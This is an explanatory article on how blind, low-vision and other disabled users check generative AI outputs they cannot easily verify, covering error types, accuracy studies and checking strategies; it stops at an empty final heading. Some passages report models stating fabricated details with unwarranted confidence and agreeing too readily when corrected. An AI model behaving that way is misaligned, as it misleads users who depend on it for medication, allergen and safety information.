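# How users verify generative AI outputs when they cannot easily check them

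## How disabled people use generative AI, and what can go wrong

Generative AI is software that produces new text, images, sound or computer code in response to a request. Many disabled people use it to meet an access need, which is something a person requires because of a disability to use or produce content. For example, a blind person might photograph a letter and ask what is in it, or a person whose illness makes long reading difficult might ask for a summary of a report in a few plain sentences. The output is often right but sometimes wrong, and the person who needed it may have no easy way to tell which. Most research on this problem concerns blind and low-vision (BLV) users, and its findings may not apply to people who are deaf, autistic or chronically ill.

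### How the tools work

Chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Google's Gemini run on large language models. Developers train these models on vast amounts of text to predict how a passage continues. The model writes an answer piece by piece, each a likely continuation of the request and the answer so far. Multimodal models can also take images or sound. They convert a photograph into numbers and process these together with the question, so a user can ask what a picture shows and then ask follow-up questions.

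The answer therefore depends partly on the picture and partly on patterns from training. When the picture is poor, the model relies more on those patterns, which can make its answer right or wrong. Garg, Morgan and colleagues (2025), in *"It's trained by non-disabled people"*, gave four models photographs of household products that blind people had taken. Two of the models recognised a pack of Tide Pods detergent from fragments of the name at the edge of the frame. Another mistook a carton of O Organics almond milk for a different brand, Horizon Organic, based on the word "organics". Researchers use the term hallucination when a model states as fact something that nothing in its input or in the world supports.

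BLV users mostly receive these answers through a screen reader, such as the widely used JAWS or NVDA, which reads the content of a screen aloud or sends it to a braille display, a device that forms braille characters with small moving pins. A screen reader presents one item after another. Its user can jump between headings or links with key combinations but cannot take in a page at a glance, so every superfluous sentence adds listening time. *AI can describe a picture* (Mirchandani, 2026) reports on a University of Maryland study in which the app Be My AI often gave blind users long replies instead of the detail they wanted.

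Image descriptions on web pages usually take the form of alt text, a short description that a screen reader speaks in place of the image. *Beyond Alt Text* (2025), an article from the American Foundation for the Blind, gives a typical example of older automatic descriptions: "Image may contain: outdoor, dog, person, grass." Even if all of this is true, it doesn't tell the listener what the person and the dog are doing. Multimodal models write full sentences and answer questions, which is why they have become so popular with BLV users.

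### What people use them for

Blind and low-vision (BLV) people mainly use generative AI to describe the physical world. *How Multimodal Large Language Models Support Access to Visual Information* (Gonzalez Penuela, Jung and colleagues, 2026) studied 20 BLV people who used an app modelled on commercial ones for two weeks in late 2024. One participant used it to find the right box during a house move. Another, a Paralympic athlete, used it while running on a treadmill to check that her guide dog was still nearby. Charts require similar help but in finer detail. For example, a blind student might ask which of five lines on a graph rises fastest.

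People with other access needs use generative AI in other ways. The University of Washington (2023) described the experiences of researchers with and without disabilities. One used it to summarise papers during spells of brain fog, an autistic author used it to draft workplace messages, and one who cannot form mental images used it to generate pictures of scenes from books. Deaf and hard-of-hearing people read live captions from speech-recognition models in meetings and lectures. For *"Game Changer" or "Overenthusiastic Drunk Acquaintance"?*, Cha, Jackson and colleagues (2026) interviewed 39 BLV software professionals, who used generative AI for tasks such as finding suitable code libraries, writing tests and producing slides.

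Be My AI is part of Be My Eyes, an app that also connects blind callers with sighted volunteers. When Garg and colleagues surveyed 86 blind and low-vision users in March 2025 about identifying products, 77% used Be My AI, 70% used Microsoft's Seeing AI and 51% used the captioning built into their screen reader. Fewer used general tools such as ChatGPT (38%) and Ray-Ban Meta glasses, which have a camera (29%). Many respondents used several tools, and half still turned to remote human helpers at least weekly. The mix looks similar among the 19 people interviewed for *More Than Just Access* (Dey, Saifuzzaman and Akter, 2026). All of them used apps such as Be My AI or Seeing AI, and the group's general chatbots included Gemini, Claude and Microsoft Copilot as well as ChatGPT.

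During 2026 several products moved from single photographs to live video. Google began offering Guided Vision in its Gemini Live app on 1 October. Keverenge (2026) explained in *Gemini Live's camera just became much more useful for accessibility* that it describes the surroundings as the phone moves and gives spoken directions, such as to pan right or step back. Several BLV respondents to the 2025 survey had wanted this sort of help from Be My AI, which commented on a photograph only after they had taken it. Seeing AI already beeped to help users bring an object or barcode into view, but more respondents made mixed or negative comments about the beeps than positive ones. ScribeMe, an app by a blind Egyptian entrepreneur, gives a running commentary through Meta glasses. Rizk, Fahmy and Ezz (2026) reported in *Blind Egyptian entrepreneur's AI app helps others 'see' the world* that it had thousands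 of users across 140 countries. Charities also give the glasses away, and Lindblom (2026) covered a gift of 20 pairs in *Partnership gifts Ray-Ban Meta Glasses to blind veterans in Detroit*.

About two-thirds of the people in the 2025 survey said they would mostly or almost always rely on AI alone to read a food label. For a medication label, 45% said they would, even though several of the tools carry warnings against this.

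### Four kinds of error

The most familiar error is fabrication, where the model describes something that is not there, such as a family picture in an empty frame. *MIRAGE* (2026) records three models' answers to the same request to identify the celestial object in an image. Gemini 3 Pro named Mars and described its southern ice cap, GPT-4.1 named Saturn and cited the rings, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 named the Moon and cited cratered highlands. A listener might take these invented details as a sign that the model had looked carefully.

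A misreading occurs when the model gets wrong something that is there, such as giving a dose as 6 mg when the label reads 8 mg. Participants in the diary study by Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues encountered such errors, including confusion between 100 mg and 200 mg. A respondent to the product survey reported that an app mistook canned pears for canned peaches, in a household where the husband is severely allergic to peaches. Less dangerous errors are just as hard to notice by ear. In *AI Generated Image Description Myths Tested*, a test by the DAISY Consortium, an accessible publishing organisation, the same Gemini model described a photograph of a toad as lit from the left after one request and from the right after a differently worded one.

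An AI description can be accurate but leave out what the user needs. A description of a bottle, for example, may give the brand, colour and size but omit the warning. One woman in the survey wanted to know the shade of a lipstick and got all the other text on the packaging. Missing information was the error that respondents reported most often, with an average of 3.8 on a scale from 1 (never) to 6 (very frequently). Wholly made-up captions were the least common, at 2.7, but this figure may understate how often they occur, because people can report only the errors they notice and a fluent fabrication may go undetected.

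Unwarranted certainty is a problem with how an answer is worded. For example, a model states that an outfit matches, although the colours are unclear in the photograph's lighting and the rest is a matter of taste. GPT-4o, the model behind the diary-study app, often gave a confident-sounding answer when text was unreadable instead of declining. One participant asked whether a piece of cheese had blue mould on it. The app answered that none was visible, but a friend standing nearby could see the mould. This case is also a misreading, and the categories often overlap. The confident wording removed a cue to check the answer, since a hesitant one might have sent the user to the friend sooner.

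All four kinds concern facts. A description can also get its facts right and still demean disabled people, which is a separate fault.

### Verification, trust and correction

Verification means finding out whether an output is right before relying on it, using something other than the output itself. The friend who looked at the cheese provided this kind of check. Going over the answer again and judging it plausible does not count, and neither does discovering a mistake through its consequences, as a diary-study participant did when they learned during boarding that the app had given a wrong seat number.

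People can trust an answer without having checked it. Participants in that study rated the trustworthiness of the app's information 3.76 out of 5 on average, but more than a fifth of its replies to their answerable follow-up questions contained false information. Noticing an error is also not enough to correct it. One survey respondent was given the name of a medicine they had never taken and knew at once that the caption was wrong, but this did not tell them what was in the bottle.

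### How often current models are wrong

The accuracy of an AI caption depends a lot on the photograph. Garg and colleagues selected 1,859 pictures, each showing one product, from a large collection taken by blind people. They kept only pictures in which people could make out the product, so any model that failed had missed something a sighted helper could have read. They counted a caption as correct if it got the product, brand and variety right and contained no major invented details.

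| Share of products correctly identified | No fault in the photo | One fault | Several faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 98.5% | 82.8% | 69.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 95.7% | 78.7% | 66.9% |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 86.1% | 55.7% | 36.1% |
| Molmo 72B | 86.8% | 48.3% | 27.8% |

The faults are mostly blur, bad framing and rotation, and about 60% of the faulty pictures had more than one. Someone who cannot see the viewfinder has the least control over these things. The score a developer would normally advertise comes from clean photographs, so it is a poor guide to how well the system will handle a blind person's photo of a kitchen cupboard. Blind people also took the pictures without faults, so the condition of the image matters here rather than who took it.

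In the diary study, the app gave false information less often in its opening descriptions than in its answers to follow-up questions. Of 551 opening descriptions, 91.8% contained no hallucination. This is a large improvement on an earlier study by some of the same researchers, in which only 32% of descriptions from a captioning model that predated multimodal models earned the top accuracy score. But the opening descriptions were only one sentence long, which left few chances for error, whereas follow-up questions asked about details. The app answered 57% of the 549 answerable questions fully correctly, gave wholly or partly false information for 22.2%, and declined to answer 10.8%. It did worst on questions about text and graphics, giving false information in 34.6% of cases, often about a cooking time or a quantity. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models may well do better.

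More recent models have been tested on charts. *How Do VLMs Behave When Blind or Misled?* (2026) reports that, on questions about 250 scientific figures, Gemini 3.1 Pro was right 81.0% of the time and GPT-5.2 78.4%. Gemini was better at counting (89.2% against 76.1%), and both did worst at recognising patterns (70% and 72%). A reader who asks about the shape of a trend is therefore more likely to get a wrong answer than one who asks how many bars there are.

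Free-form descriptions of charts can fail in another way, by leaving out important points. *ChartFI* (Wang, Shao and colleagues, 2026) had seven models describe 896 complex charts from research papers and used another model as the judge, whose scores agreed fairly well with those of human experts. GPT-5.4 came first with 0.95 out of 1 for faithfulness to the chart, but it scored only 0.34 for coverage, which measures how well the points in a description match those in a reference text. Some of that gap may be unfair to the models, because the reference texts drew on the papers' discussion of each chart. Even so, a BLV reader could get a description that is nearly all true but omits much of what the chart was meant to show. When the models made false statements, they often mixed up which colour stood for which category or misjudged the height of a bar with no number printed on it.

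Models can struggle to report exact values from charts, even when they have the underlying data. In *Chart-Supported or Model-Supplied?*, Eliza and Rahman (2026) asked three models to describe charts and label each claim by its basis. They then compared the numbers in claims labelled as coming directly from the input with the underlying data, allowing a small margin. About 80% matched for Gemini 3.5 Flash and 79% for GPT-5.4. These figures combine runs in which the model saw only the image with runs in which it also had material such as the data table. Supplying that material raised GPT-5.4's agreement by only 4.5 percentage points. The check was automatic and can err in either direction, because a number that matches the table may belong to the wrong country, and one that doesn't match may be a legitimate calculation.

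Live guidance is harder still. *VIABench* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tests models on 530 videos by visually impaired people and 231 staged ones. GPT-5, the best model tested, scored 62.9 out of 100 on questions about a scene and 51.7 on step-by-step guidance toward a goal. It averaged 21.9 on warning the user unprompted, with 18.9 for obstacles and 8.7 for pedestrian traffic lights. GPT-5 also graded the answers to the questions and the guidance, including its own, so its lead on those two tasks is somewhat suspect. Some failures had little to do with vision. Asked to help find an object, a model might locate it correctly and then tell the blind user to "pick it up" without saying where to reach.

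## When checking an answer needs the same help as getting it

A sighted person who asks a chatbot what a photograph shows can glance at the photograph with almost no effort, often before deciding to check the answer. A blind person who asks the same question cannot, because seeing the photograph is what they needed help with. This is a shared access barrier, meaning that checking the output requires the same help the user asked the AI for.

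### Where the barrier appears

In *An Autoethnographic Case Study of Generative Artificial Intelligence's Utility for Accessibility*, Glazko, Yamagami and colleagues (2023) describe the problem from their own experience. Seven accessibility researchers recorded how they used AI tools from March to early June 2023. Some were not disabled, while others were blind, hard of hearing, neurodivergent or chronically ill. Each kept notes on whether a tool had met an access need, and a second team member sorted the notes into themes. To preserve anonymity, they published the results as vignettes about characters such as "Mia" and "Jay", some of whom combine two people's experiences.

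Mia has a chronic illness that causes spells of brain fog. With no good way to skim research papers, Mia turned to ChatPDF, a chatbot that answers questions about documents. It sometimes "nailed an answer" but often gave completely wrong ones, and once incorrectly reported that something was missing from a paper. To find such errors, Mia would have to read the paper, which is the work ChatPDF was supposed to save. Mia did notice one subtle distortion of an argument about disabled people, but only because Mia already knew that paper very well.

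Jay, a legally blind software developer who uses a screen reader, wanted a chart comparing different settings for a topic model, a program that sorts the words in a collection of texts into themes. GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant, gave him ten versions of the plotting code. He read through them, picked the one that seemed best and looked up the documentation for the functions it used. He had the skills to check the code this way, but he couldn't check how the chart looked. A colleague he showed it to said it "didn't make any sense at all". Designing a chart normally involves generating it, looking at it, changing the code and looking again, and Jay needs another person's help each time the chart has to be looked at.

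Mia's other task that day went better. With the brain fog getting worse, Mia had GPT-4 and Bing turn web pages into formatted references for a paper. The references contained invented details, and some had the wrong entry type, but Mia didn't mind because checking a finished reference field by field was much easier than composing one. So Mia met the barrier in one task but not the other, with the same impairment on the same day. Ally, another character, cannot form mental images and used Midjourney to draw scenes from a novel. She did not meet the barrier, because she can see the drawing and compare it with the passage.

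Glazko and colleagues conclude that the tools helped most when an answer was easy to verify or little depended on it, and least when verification required "the same or a similar accommodation" as getting the answer. A study of seven accessibility researchers cannot show how common the problem is, and the tools of early 2023 made more mistakes than current ones. With a more accurate model, Mia would have fewer errors to find but would still have to read the paper to find them.

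The barrier can be the source, the output or the checking tool. Mia's source is a paper that is too hard for her to read, and Jay's output is a chart he cannot see. Some systems explain an answer with a heatmap, which colours the parts of an image that most influenced the model, but a blind user cannot see that either.

Asking the AI more questions does not always solve the problem. In *Beyond Being Accurate*, Kim, Oskiper and colleagues (2026) studied whether spoken descriptions could let blind and low-vision people work with 3D models, the digital shapes used in 3D printing. Researchers acted as an AI assistant and answered questions from prepared scripts. Ten participants each built what they understood in modelling clay, then asked for one change to the design. The descriptions gave them a fair general impression of the shape but consistently too little detail to specify a change. To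 edit the shape, they needed to know about features they had not known to ask about. The same limit applies to checking an answer, because a follow-up question can test only the details that the user thinks of.

### Lack of time and lack of expertise

Many people who can see, hear and read without difficulty also fail to check AI answers. *It's like a rubber duck that talks back* (2024), a study of people using generative AI for data analysis, gives two common reasons. One participant tried to verify everything but found this took a lot of time and was "not always possible or feasible". Another had trouble verifying answers in fields they did not know well.

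These problems differ from a shared access barrier in what would solve them. More time would help the first participant, and a textbook or a knowledgeable colleague would help the second. Jay had the expertise and put in the time, but he still couldn't see his chart.

Access technology also makes ordinary checks slower. *Finding the Signal in the Noise* (Kodandaram, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research in which blind people spent an average of 106 seconds navigating search results, compared with about 36 for sighted people. Blind searchers also opened about 4 links per query, compared with 13 for sighted searchers. Looking up an answer therefore takes more effort for blind people, though this is not strictly a shared access barrier, because both groups could read the pages. A poorly built chatbot adds to the work. A participant in the interviews by Dey and colleagues could hear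 an answer through JAWS but could not find it on the page to copy it, which makes it hard to paste the answer elsewhere for checking.

### Deaf, dyslexic and partially sighted users, and blind experts

Researchers have studied blind and low-vision users more than other groups, so what this section says about Deaf and dyslexic people has to rely on the definition rather than on findings.

Suppose a Deaf employee is following a meeting through automatic captions. The speaker says "we can't ship in May", but the caption reads "we can ship in May". The employee can't check the caption against the audio, because that requires hearing. During the meeting, they can ask the speaker to type the date into the chat, and the slides may also give it. A day later, with only a recording left, the employee is in much the same position as Jay. A hard-of-hearing colleague might catch the word "can't" by replaying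 the recording.

A dyslexic tenant who asks for a simpler version of a rental contract can usually still read the original, so the barrier to checking is mostly the time and effort it takes. They can check a single clause, such as the notice period, and leave the rest. Text-to-speech software can help if they have trouble decoding print. If they have trouble following long, involved sentences, hearing the contract read aloud will not help much, and they will still struggle to check the simplified version. Glazko and colleagues thought AI had promise for simplifying text but did not explore this use in depth.

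Some impairments change from day to day. Mia could put off checking a summary until the brain fog lifted, if the work could wait. In *Temp access*, Glazko (2025) describes an illness that temporarily affected her speech, visual processing and use of her hands. When it was at its worst, she cared more about having any access at all than about the quality of the output, and she began to weigh the drawbacks only after her condition had stabilised. This is one person's account, but it suggests that people may do the least checking during periods when they most depend on the tools.

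People with partial sight can sometimes check an answer themselves, depending on the print, the lighting and how tired their eyes are. Someone who magnifies text on a phone may easily read the dose on a white medicine box but be unable to read small silver print on a glossy packet. Dey and colleagues interviewed only people who mainly use a screen reader, not those who mainly use magnification. Findings from such studies probably overstate the barrier for people who can sometimes look for themselves.

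Blind people who know a subject can catch some errors without sight. One of Dey and colleagues' participants noticed a mistake in a measurement task because they knew the subject. Adnin and Das (2024), in *I look at it as the king of knowledge*, found the same thing in interviews with 19 blind people. Participants tried Be My AI on a photograph of a man walking a dog, and the app said the dog was a guide dog that appeared to be a Rottweiler. Three participants doubted this because Rottweilers rarely work as guide dogs. One of them, Ethan, told the app to prove it, and the app replied that it had assumed so because the man had a white cane, though nothing in the picture identified the dog as a guide dog.

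This kind of knowledge exposes implausible errors, but not errors that sound as likely as the truth. Be My AI told another participant, Daisy, that her raincoat had a pattern of hearts and stars, when the pattern was clouds and raindrops. Knowing about raincoats would not reveal the mistake, because either pattern is plausible. Dey and colleagues add that people often turn to AI precisely when they have no other way of knowing, which is when they have the least background knowledge.

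### When a check is worth its cost

Even a possible check may not be worth making. Let p be the chance that an answer is wrong and L the loss if the user acts on a wrong answer. Let d be the chance that a check catches an error that is there, and c the cost of the check. A user who never checks loses p × L on average. A user who checks pays c every time and still suffers from the errors that slip through, which comes to c + p × L × (1 − d). The second figure is smaller than the first when

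p × L × d > c.

This assumes that catching an error avoids the whole loss and that the check never casts doubt on a correct answer.

Suppose an app reads out the address on a printed invitation. It is wrong 5% of the time, and a wrong address leads to 200 minutes of wasted travel. A sighted user checks the address by looking at the card, which takes half a minute and catches 90% of errors. A blind user photographs the card again, runs it through a second app and compares the two answers, which takes 15 minutes and catches half of the errors.

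| | Sighted user | Blind user |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the check catches an error (d) | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Cost of the check (c) | 0.5 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Average loss that the check prevents (p × L × d) | 9 minutes | 5 minutes |
| Average total cost with the check | 1.5 minutes | 20 minutes |
| Average total cost without the check | 10 minutes | 10 minutes |
| Loss above which the check pays | about 11 minutes | 600 minutes |

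Checking saves the sighted user 9 minutes and takes half a minute. It would save the blind user 5 minutes and take 15, so it is reasonable for them not to check. Even a check that caught every error would save them only 10 minutes on average, less than the 15 it takes, so in this example the blind user needs a faster check more than a more reliable one.

Unchecked answers can still be wrong. The blind user, who skips the check, loses an average of 10 minutes per answer, while the sighted user, who checks, loses 1.5 minutes using the same app with the same error rate.

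The numbers are invented, but a catch rate of one half is plausible. In *I'm Always a Little Skeptical of It* (Perera, Ananthanarayan and colleagues, 2026), all 12 blind participants checked AI's work on spreadsheets but missed roughly half of the visual errors.

Whether a check is worth making also depends on the kind of question. If an error would lose the blind user 200 minutes, the check is worth making once the error rate passes 15%. In the diary study by Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues, the error rate was about 8% for opening descriptions and 22% for answers to follow-up questions. At those rates, the check would be worth the blind user's time for follow-up answers but not for opening descriptions, while a sighted user would benefit from checking both.

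Some of the burden of checking is hard to measure in minutes. Asking a person to look may mean interrupting a colleague or showing private post to a neighbour, and many BLV people use AI partly so they can ask for help less often. The American Foundation for the Blind's *The AI Quagmire* (2026) draws on a survey of 1,070 disabled AI users in the United States and 665 without disabilities. Participants praised AI for the independence it gave them but still relied on people to double-check it. For example, BLV participants asked sighted people to verify image descriptions. Cha and colleagues point out that deciding whether to check is also work.

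A wrong answer can also do far more harm than a wasted journey. If the answer concerns an allergen or the dose of a medicine, even a slow and unreliable check is worth making. Yet nearly half of respondents in Garg and colleagues' survey were ready to rely on AI alone for a medication label. Some may have no way to check when they need the medicine, and others may underestimate the chance of an error.

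### How blind users decide

Between January and March 2024, Adnin and Das interviewed people who used Be My AI and chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot. They found that context, stakes, verifiability and believability shaped the decision to check.

Context is how someone will use the answer. Participants were more likely to check anything medical, financial, professional or public than something for their own use. One participant, Julia, asks a sighted person to check AI-written image descriptions before she publishes them for other screen reader users. Stakes can differ within one context. A cook who has the app read a food packet has more reason to check the allergens than the heating time. Verifiability is how easily the user can check the answer, which for a picture often depends on whether a sighted person is available. Believability is how right the answer seems, and participants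 often skipped the check when nothing seemed "fishy".

These factors fit the calculation fairly well. Context and stakes make up L, the loss. Verifiability covers both c and d. Believability is the user's estimate of p, and it is the weak point because users can decide well only if that estimate is roughly right. The factors can also conflict. Adnin and Das note that someone may check a convincing answer because a mistake would be serious, or accept a slightly doubtful one because nobody is around to look.

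Participants' ideas of how the tools work influenced their estimates. Most believed a chatbot pulls its answers from the internet, and Ethan called ChatGPT "Google search on steroids". People who used ChatGPT 3.5 believed this too, although that version could not search the web. Others pictured a huge database. One of them, Sara, called ChatGPT "the king of knowledge" and reasoned that if it had no answer, there was none to find. Both beliefs led people to expect the tools to be especially good at factual questions, since a search engine or a database returns what someone has stored in it. A language model doesn't retrieve stored answers this way, so it can produce a fluent answer with no factual basis.

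Many chatbots now search the web, so the first picture is less wrong than it was. But they still write the answer themselves after searching, and can get it wrong.

Some participants also blamed themselves for errors, which protected their trust in the tools. When Be My AI described a picture wrongly, they first assumed they had taken a bad photograph. Ethan took the same view of chatbots: "If I get a bad response, I gave it a bad prompt." Photo quality does affect accuracy, so blaming the photograph is often sensible. But users who always blame themselves never learn how often the tool fails on a good photograph.

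Better understanding does not guarantee more caution. Four participants, all with a programming background or a partner in the technology sector, knew that chatbots work by predicting words. One of them, Adam, put the accuracy of ChatGPT's general answers at "99.999%". Kevin, who was more sceptical, still put it at 90%. Adnin and Das did not measure whether mistaken ideas cause trust, and the interviews suggest that good experiences and convenience also matter. Distrust does not always lead to checking either. In focus groups run by Johnson, Lewis and colleagues for *I Don't Trust it, but I Use it*, many disabled participants were sceptical of generative AI but kept using it because they needed it.

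### Why wrong answers can seem right

Blind users may also underestimate p because a wrong description sounds much like a right one. Huh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Long-Form Answers to Visual Questions from Blind and Low Vision People*, tested this with questions that BLV people had asked about their own photographs. They collected answers from GPT-4V, an early version of Gemini and people experienced in describing images. Twenty BLV and twenty sighted people then rated the answers on several scales, including how likely each was to be correct. Some raters had no access to the picture, while others could see it or, if they were BLV, heard a short description of it.

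BLV raters gave all three kinds of answer high marks for plausibility, averaging 0.84 out of 1. Sighted raters who could see the picture scored correctness instead, and they rated Gemini's answers well below the others because they contained false information. The gap shows the value of seeing the picture, but it does not show that BLV people are more trusting, because the two groups rated different things and only one could see the picture. A fairer comparison is with sighted people who rated the answers without the picture. Huh and colleagues report that BLV raters tended to find incorrect answers more plausible than sighted raters did.

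In follow-up interviews, blind and low-vision (BLV) raters said that detail made an answer more believable and signs of uncertainty made it less so. GPT-4V and the human describers often mentioned that a photograph was blurred. Gemini rarely did, and raters trusted its short, unhedged answers even though they lacked detail. When someone asked for the expiry date on a packet of non-dairy cheese, Gemini gave a date, although GPT-4V replied that the image was too blurry to read and the human describer said that the date was not visible.

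This was typical. Crowd workers, who are recruited online for small tasks, had judged by majority vote that 38% of the 600 questions in the full collection could not be answered from the photograph. GPT-4V recognised 82% of these as unanswerable, and Gemini only 14%. So Gemini, which more often answered when it should have declined, gave the raters fewer reasons for doubt. Both models date from 2023 and newer ones may decline more readily, but a rater who hears an answer without seeing the picture can still judge it only by its wording.

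Sixteen of the 20 BLV raters were totally blind, so the study provides little evidence about people with more usable sight. The raters also judged answers to other people's questions. Someone asking about their own kitchen cupboard knows what they bought last week and might find a wrong answer less convincing.

### How the general public checks

Sighted people also rely on whether an answer seems right. *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues, 2026) reports a May 2025 survey of 1,503 people in the United States, with a sample that matched the population on age, gender, race, region and income. Seventy per cent said generative AI makes mistakes at least sometimes. The survey also asked people to say in their own words whether, why and how they check its results, and 890 gave a usable answer. Of these, 75% said they check at least some of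 the time, and 24% said they rarely or never do.

People who say they check an answer may not check it well. Only 25% described comparing the answer with another source, such as a search engine or a website. Some of the others may do so without having mentioned it, but others read the answer for tone or grammar, which does not test whether it is true. Those who did not check often gave reasons that fit the calculation above. They said that they used AI only for unimportant things, or that checking would use up the time AI had saved. One wrote, "I'm using AI to be quick and that's an extra step."

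Another 11% said they check when a result looks suspicious, seems absurd or contradicts what they know. This is a sensible way to save effort, but Kelley and colleagues warn that it can lead people to skip the check when an answer contains only mistakes that are hard to spot. The risk is greater for a BLV user asking about an image. A sighted person may notice that the picture does not match the description, but a BLV user often has only the description, and a date read from a blurry photo of a packet sounds the same as one read from a sharp photo.

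The survey also tested the wording of notices that AI products might display. Respondents marked the words and phrases they liked or found helpful and those they did not. They preferred advice on checking to warnings about mistakes. People who liked the phrase "Verify the results" outnumbered those who disliked it by four to one, compared with 1.5 to one for "AI can make mistakes". Most respondents already knew that AI makes mistakes, so they learned little from the warning, and some wanted more detail on how to check.

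These ratings measure what people like to read, which may differ from what gets them to check. Three of the five researchers work at Google, which has an interest in notices that don't put customers off. Still, the preference for advice is understandable, and it matters more when checking is hard. A sighted reader who sees "Verify the results" under a description of a photograph knows what to do. To be useful to a blind reader, the notice would have to name a check they can carry out, such as scanning the barcode or calling a sighted volunteer.

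## How users check answers now and how many errors they catch

Blind people already have many ways to check an answer without sight. They can feel the object, compare the answer with what they know, take another photograph, try a second app or ask someone. Each method catches only some errors. Most of the evidence comes from interviews, which show what people do but not how often it works. In two studies where researchers watched blind people check AI output and counted the errors, participants missed about half of the mistakes in naming objects and about half of the visual mistakes in spreadsheets.

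*Misfitting With AI* (Alharbi, Lor and colleagues, 2024) describes the methods in most detail. The researchers interviewed 26 people in the United States in September and October 2023. One had low vision, and the rest could perceive light at most. Before the interview, each person sent in three app answers: one they trusted, one they were unsure about and one they doubted. Everyone used Seeing AI, but only seven used Be My AI, which was new at the time, so many of the errors they described come from older software that reads text aloud or names objects.

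### Errors with layouts, languages and cultural objects

Apps read printed pages using optical character recognition (OCR), which turns a picture of text into text that a computer can speak. The app then has to choose a reading order. Seeing AI seemed to favour text on the same horizontal line, which works for a letter but jumbles anything in columns. One participant who wanted the recipe on a brownie box heard some nutrition information, a couple of lines of the recipe, and then more nutrition information. Another couldn't work out from a class schedule which professor taught which class. On forms, the app read the words beside a checkbox without mentioning the box, so the listener didn't know there was anything to fill in.

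A misread date is harder to catch than the jumbled recipe, which anyone listening will realise is wrong. The app Seeing AI read "10/01" in a work document as a deadline of 1 October, when it meant 10 January. Both dates are plausible, and the listener never heard the original digits.

The apps also did badly with languages other than English and with products less common in the United States. One participant got nothing usable from Korean text. Another tried to read an edition of the Quran with Arabic and English side by side, and the app failed even on the English, apparently because of the Arabic. A third spent about six minutes looking for the barcode on a product from a Mexican grocery, and then the app could not recognise it.

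A Khmer-speaking participant had a T-shirt showing an apsara, a crowned dancer from Cambodian tradition, which Seeing AI described as an animal. The participant rejected this at once because they owned no shirts with animals on them, but someone sorting a relative's laundry might have believed it. Blind users whose languages and belongings the tools handle poorly therefore have more to check than other blind users.

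### Touch, hearing and smell

Participants often checked objects by touch and sound. One shakes cans, because beans, corn and tomatoes sound different. An app described another participant's pack as possibly an ice pop or an ice cream bar, but the participant could feel three corn cobs through the cellophane. A third was told that a shirt was light blue but doubted it, because the material felt like their lavender shirt. They recognised the shirt by touch and remembered its colour, so this check would not have worked on a newly bought shirt.

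Blind users can tell dill from oregano by smell once the jar is open. But Hong and Kacorri (2024) point out in *Understanding How Blind Users Handle Object Recognition Errors* that neither touch nor smell is practical for distant objects or whole scenes. Touch and smell also can't confirm information that appears only in print, such as a flavour, an expiry date or a dose.

### Prior knowledge and context

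Regular users of OCR correct many mistakes without stopping to check. People interviewed by Alharbi and colleagues knew that "dot corn" in a web address meant "dot com" and that "Heetos" were Cheetos. One tried Be My AI in a bar they knew well and noticed that it listed brands the bar didn't sell. *Everyday Uncertainty* (Tang, Abdolrahmani and colleagues, 2025) reports similar cases from interviews with 20 blind screen reader users in 2024. One man was about to microwave a package that Seeing AI had called a hot pie when he realised it was macaroni and cheese.

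Context is most useful for catching errors in words, because most misspellings don't form a sensible alternative. It helps much less with numbers. For example, a listener who hears a telephone extension with two digits swapped has no reason to doubt it.

Prior knowledge can also lead users to doubt a correct answer. A teacher used Be My AI in a staff room, and it described a vending machine. The teacher had worked in several schools and never come across one in a staff room, so they asked a colleague, who confirmed that it was there.

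### Testing the tool on something familiar

When Alharbi and colleagues asked participants what they would advise a new user, most recommended trying the app on things the user already knows, to learn where it tends to fail. One participant did this with a sighted partner and concluded that OCR struggles with colourful packaging.

These tests show how the tool performs in general, but the next answer may still be wrong. They also work only if the user knows the right answer. A blind member of Tang and colleagues' team tested Be My AI on a radiator panel by switching the controls on and off, changing his questions and listening for changes in the description. He learned that many details were wrong only when he later checked with his partner. For example, the app had described the power button as green when it was unlit.

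The results of such tests can also go out of date. Through constant experimentation, one of Tang and colleagues' participants had learned some specific questions she could ask Be My AI, but she felt that the models changed almost daily. A tool may improve at a task a user has given up on, or get worse at one they rely on.

### Retaking the photograph

A second photograph can fix blur or bad framing. If it produces a different answer, the user also learns that at least one of the two answers is wrong. If the answer stays the same, the app may have read the label correctly or may have made the same mistake twice.

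It is hard to take a better photograph without knowing what was wrong with the first. Seeing AI announces which edges of a document are in view, but participants had to work out for themselves which way to move the phone and how far. One said that it "feels like a game". Round medicine bottles were especially hard because the user has to turn the bottle to capture the rest of the text. Several participants wanted directions like those a person would give, such as "more to the left", which some newer live-video tools offer.

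### Asking follow-up questions

Users of Be My AI and chatbots can challenge an answer, but the reply comes from the same model that may have made the mistake. One participant in the interviews by Alharbi and colleagues sent Be My AI a photograph of themselves on a nature trail, and it described their white cane as a hiking pole. When they asked whether it was a hiking pole or a white cane, the app again said it was a hiking pole. Another participant told Be My AI that it had given the wrong extension number for their office phone, and it apologised.

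The participant had already found out by other means that the number was wrong, so the apology didn't reveal the error. The person with the cane had noticed that ChatGPT usually agrees when a user corrects it, and a model that agrees easily will do so whether or not the user is right.

Follow-up questions help more when the answers include something the user can check separately. If an app says that a carton has a screw cap on the left, the user can feel for it. A match is some evidence that the app is describing the right object, although it may still have misread the date beside the cap.

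### Trying another app or device

Cross-checking means comparing an answer with one from another model, another run or another source. One participant interviewed by Alharbi and colleagues reads letters from college with both Seeing AI and a portable scanner. A participant in Tang and colleagues' study combines Seeing AI's descriptions of clothes with the shop's labels, because she likes to have at least two sources before she decides.

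If two tools disagree, the user knows there is a problem but not which answer to believe. One person who photographed a room got "clock" from one app and "hat" from another, and wasn't sure the object was either. Agreement is also weaker evidence than it seems, because different models can make the same mistake.

The second tool must also be able to do the task. One participant knew that Be My AI had listed the buttons on a grill in the wrong order but couldn't use Seeing AI instead, because the buttons had symbols on them and Seeing AI was built to read text.

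The participant with the office phone made the most decisive check in these interviews, and it needed no second image description. They dialled the number that Be My AI had given for the phone. Their own phone would have rung if the number were right, but they reached the school counsellor instead. Another participant looks up unfamiliar brands online, which proves less. A search can show that the brand exists and makes that kind of product, but not that this packet is one of its products.

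### A test with household products

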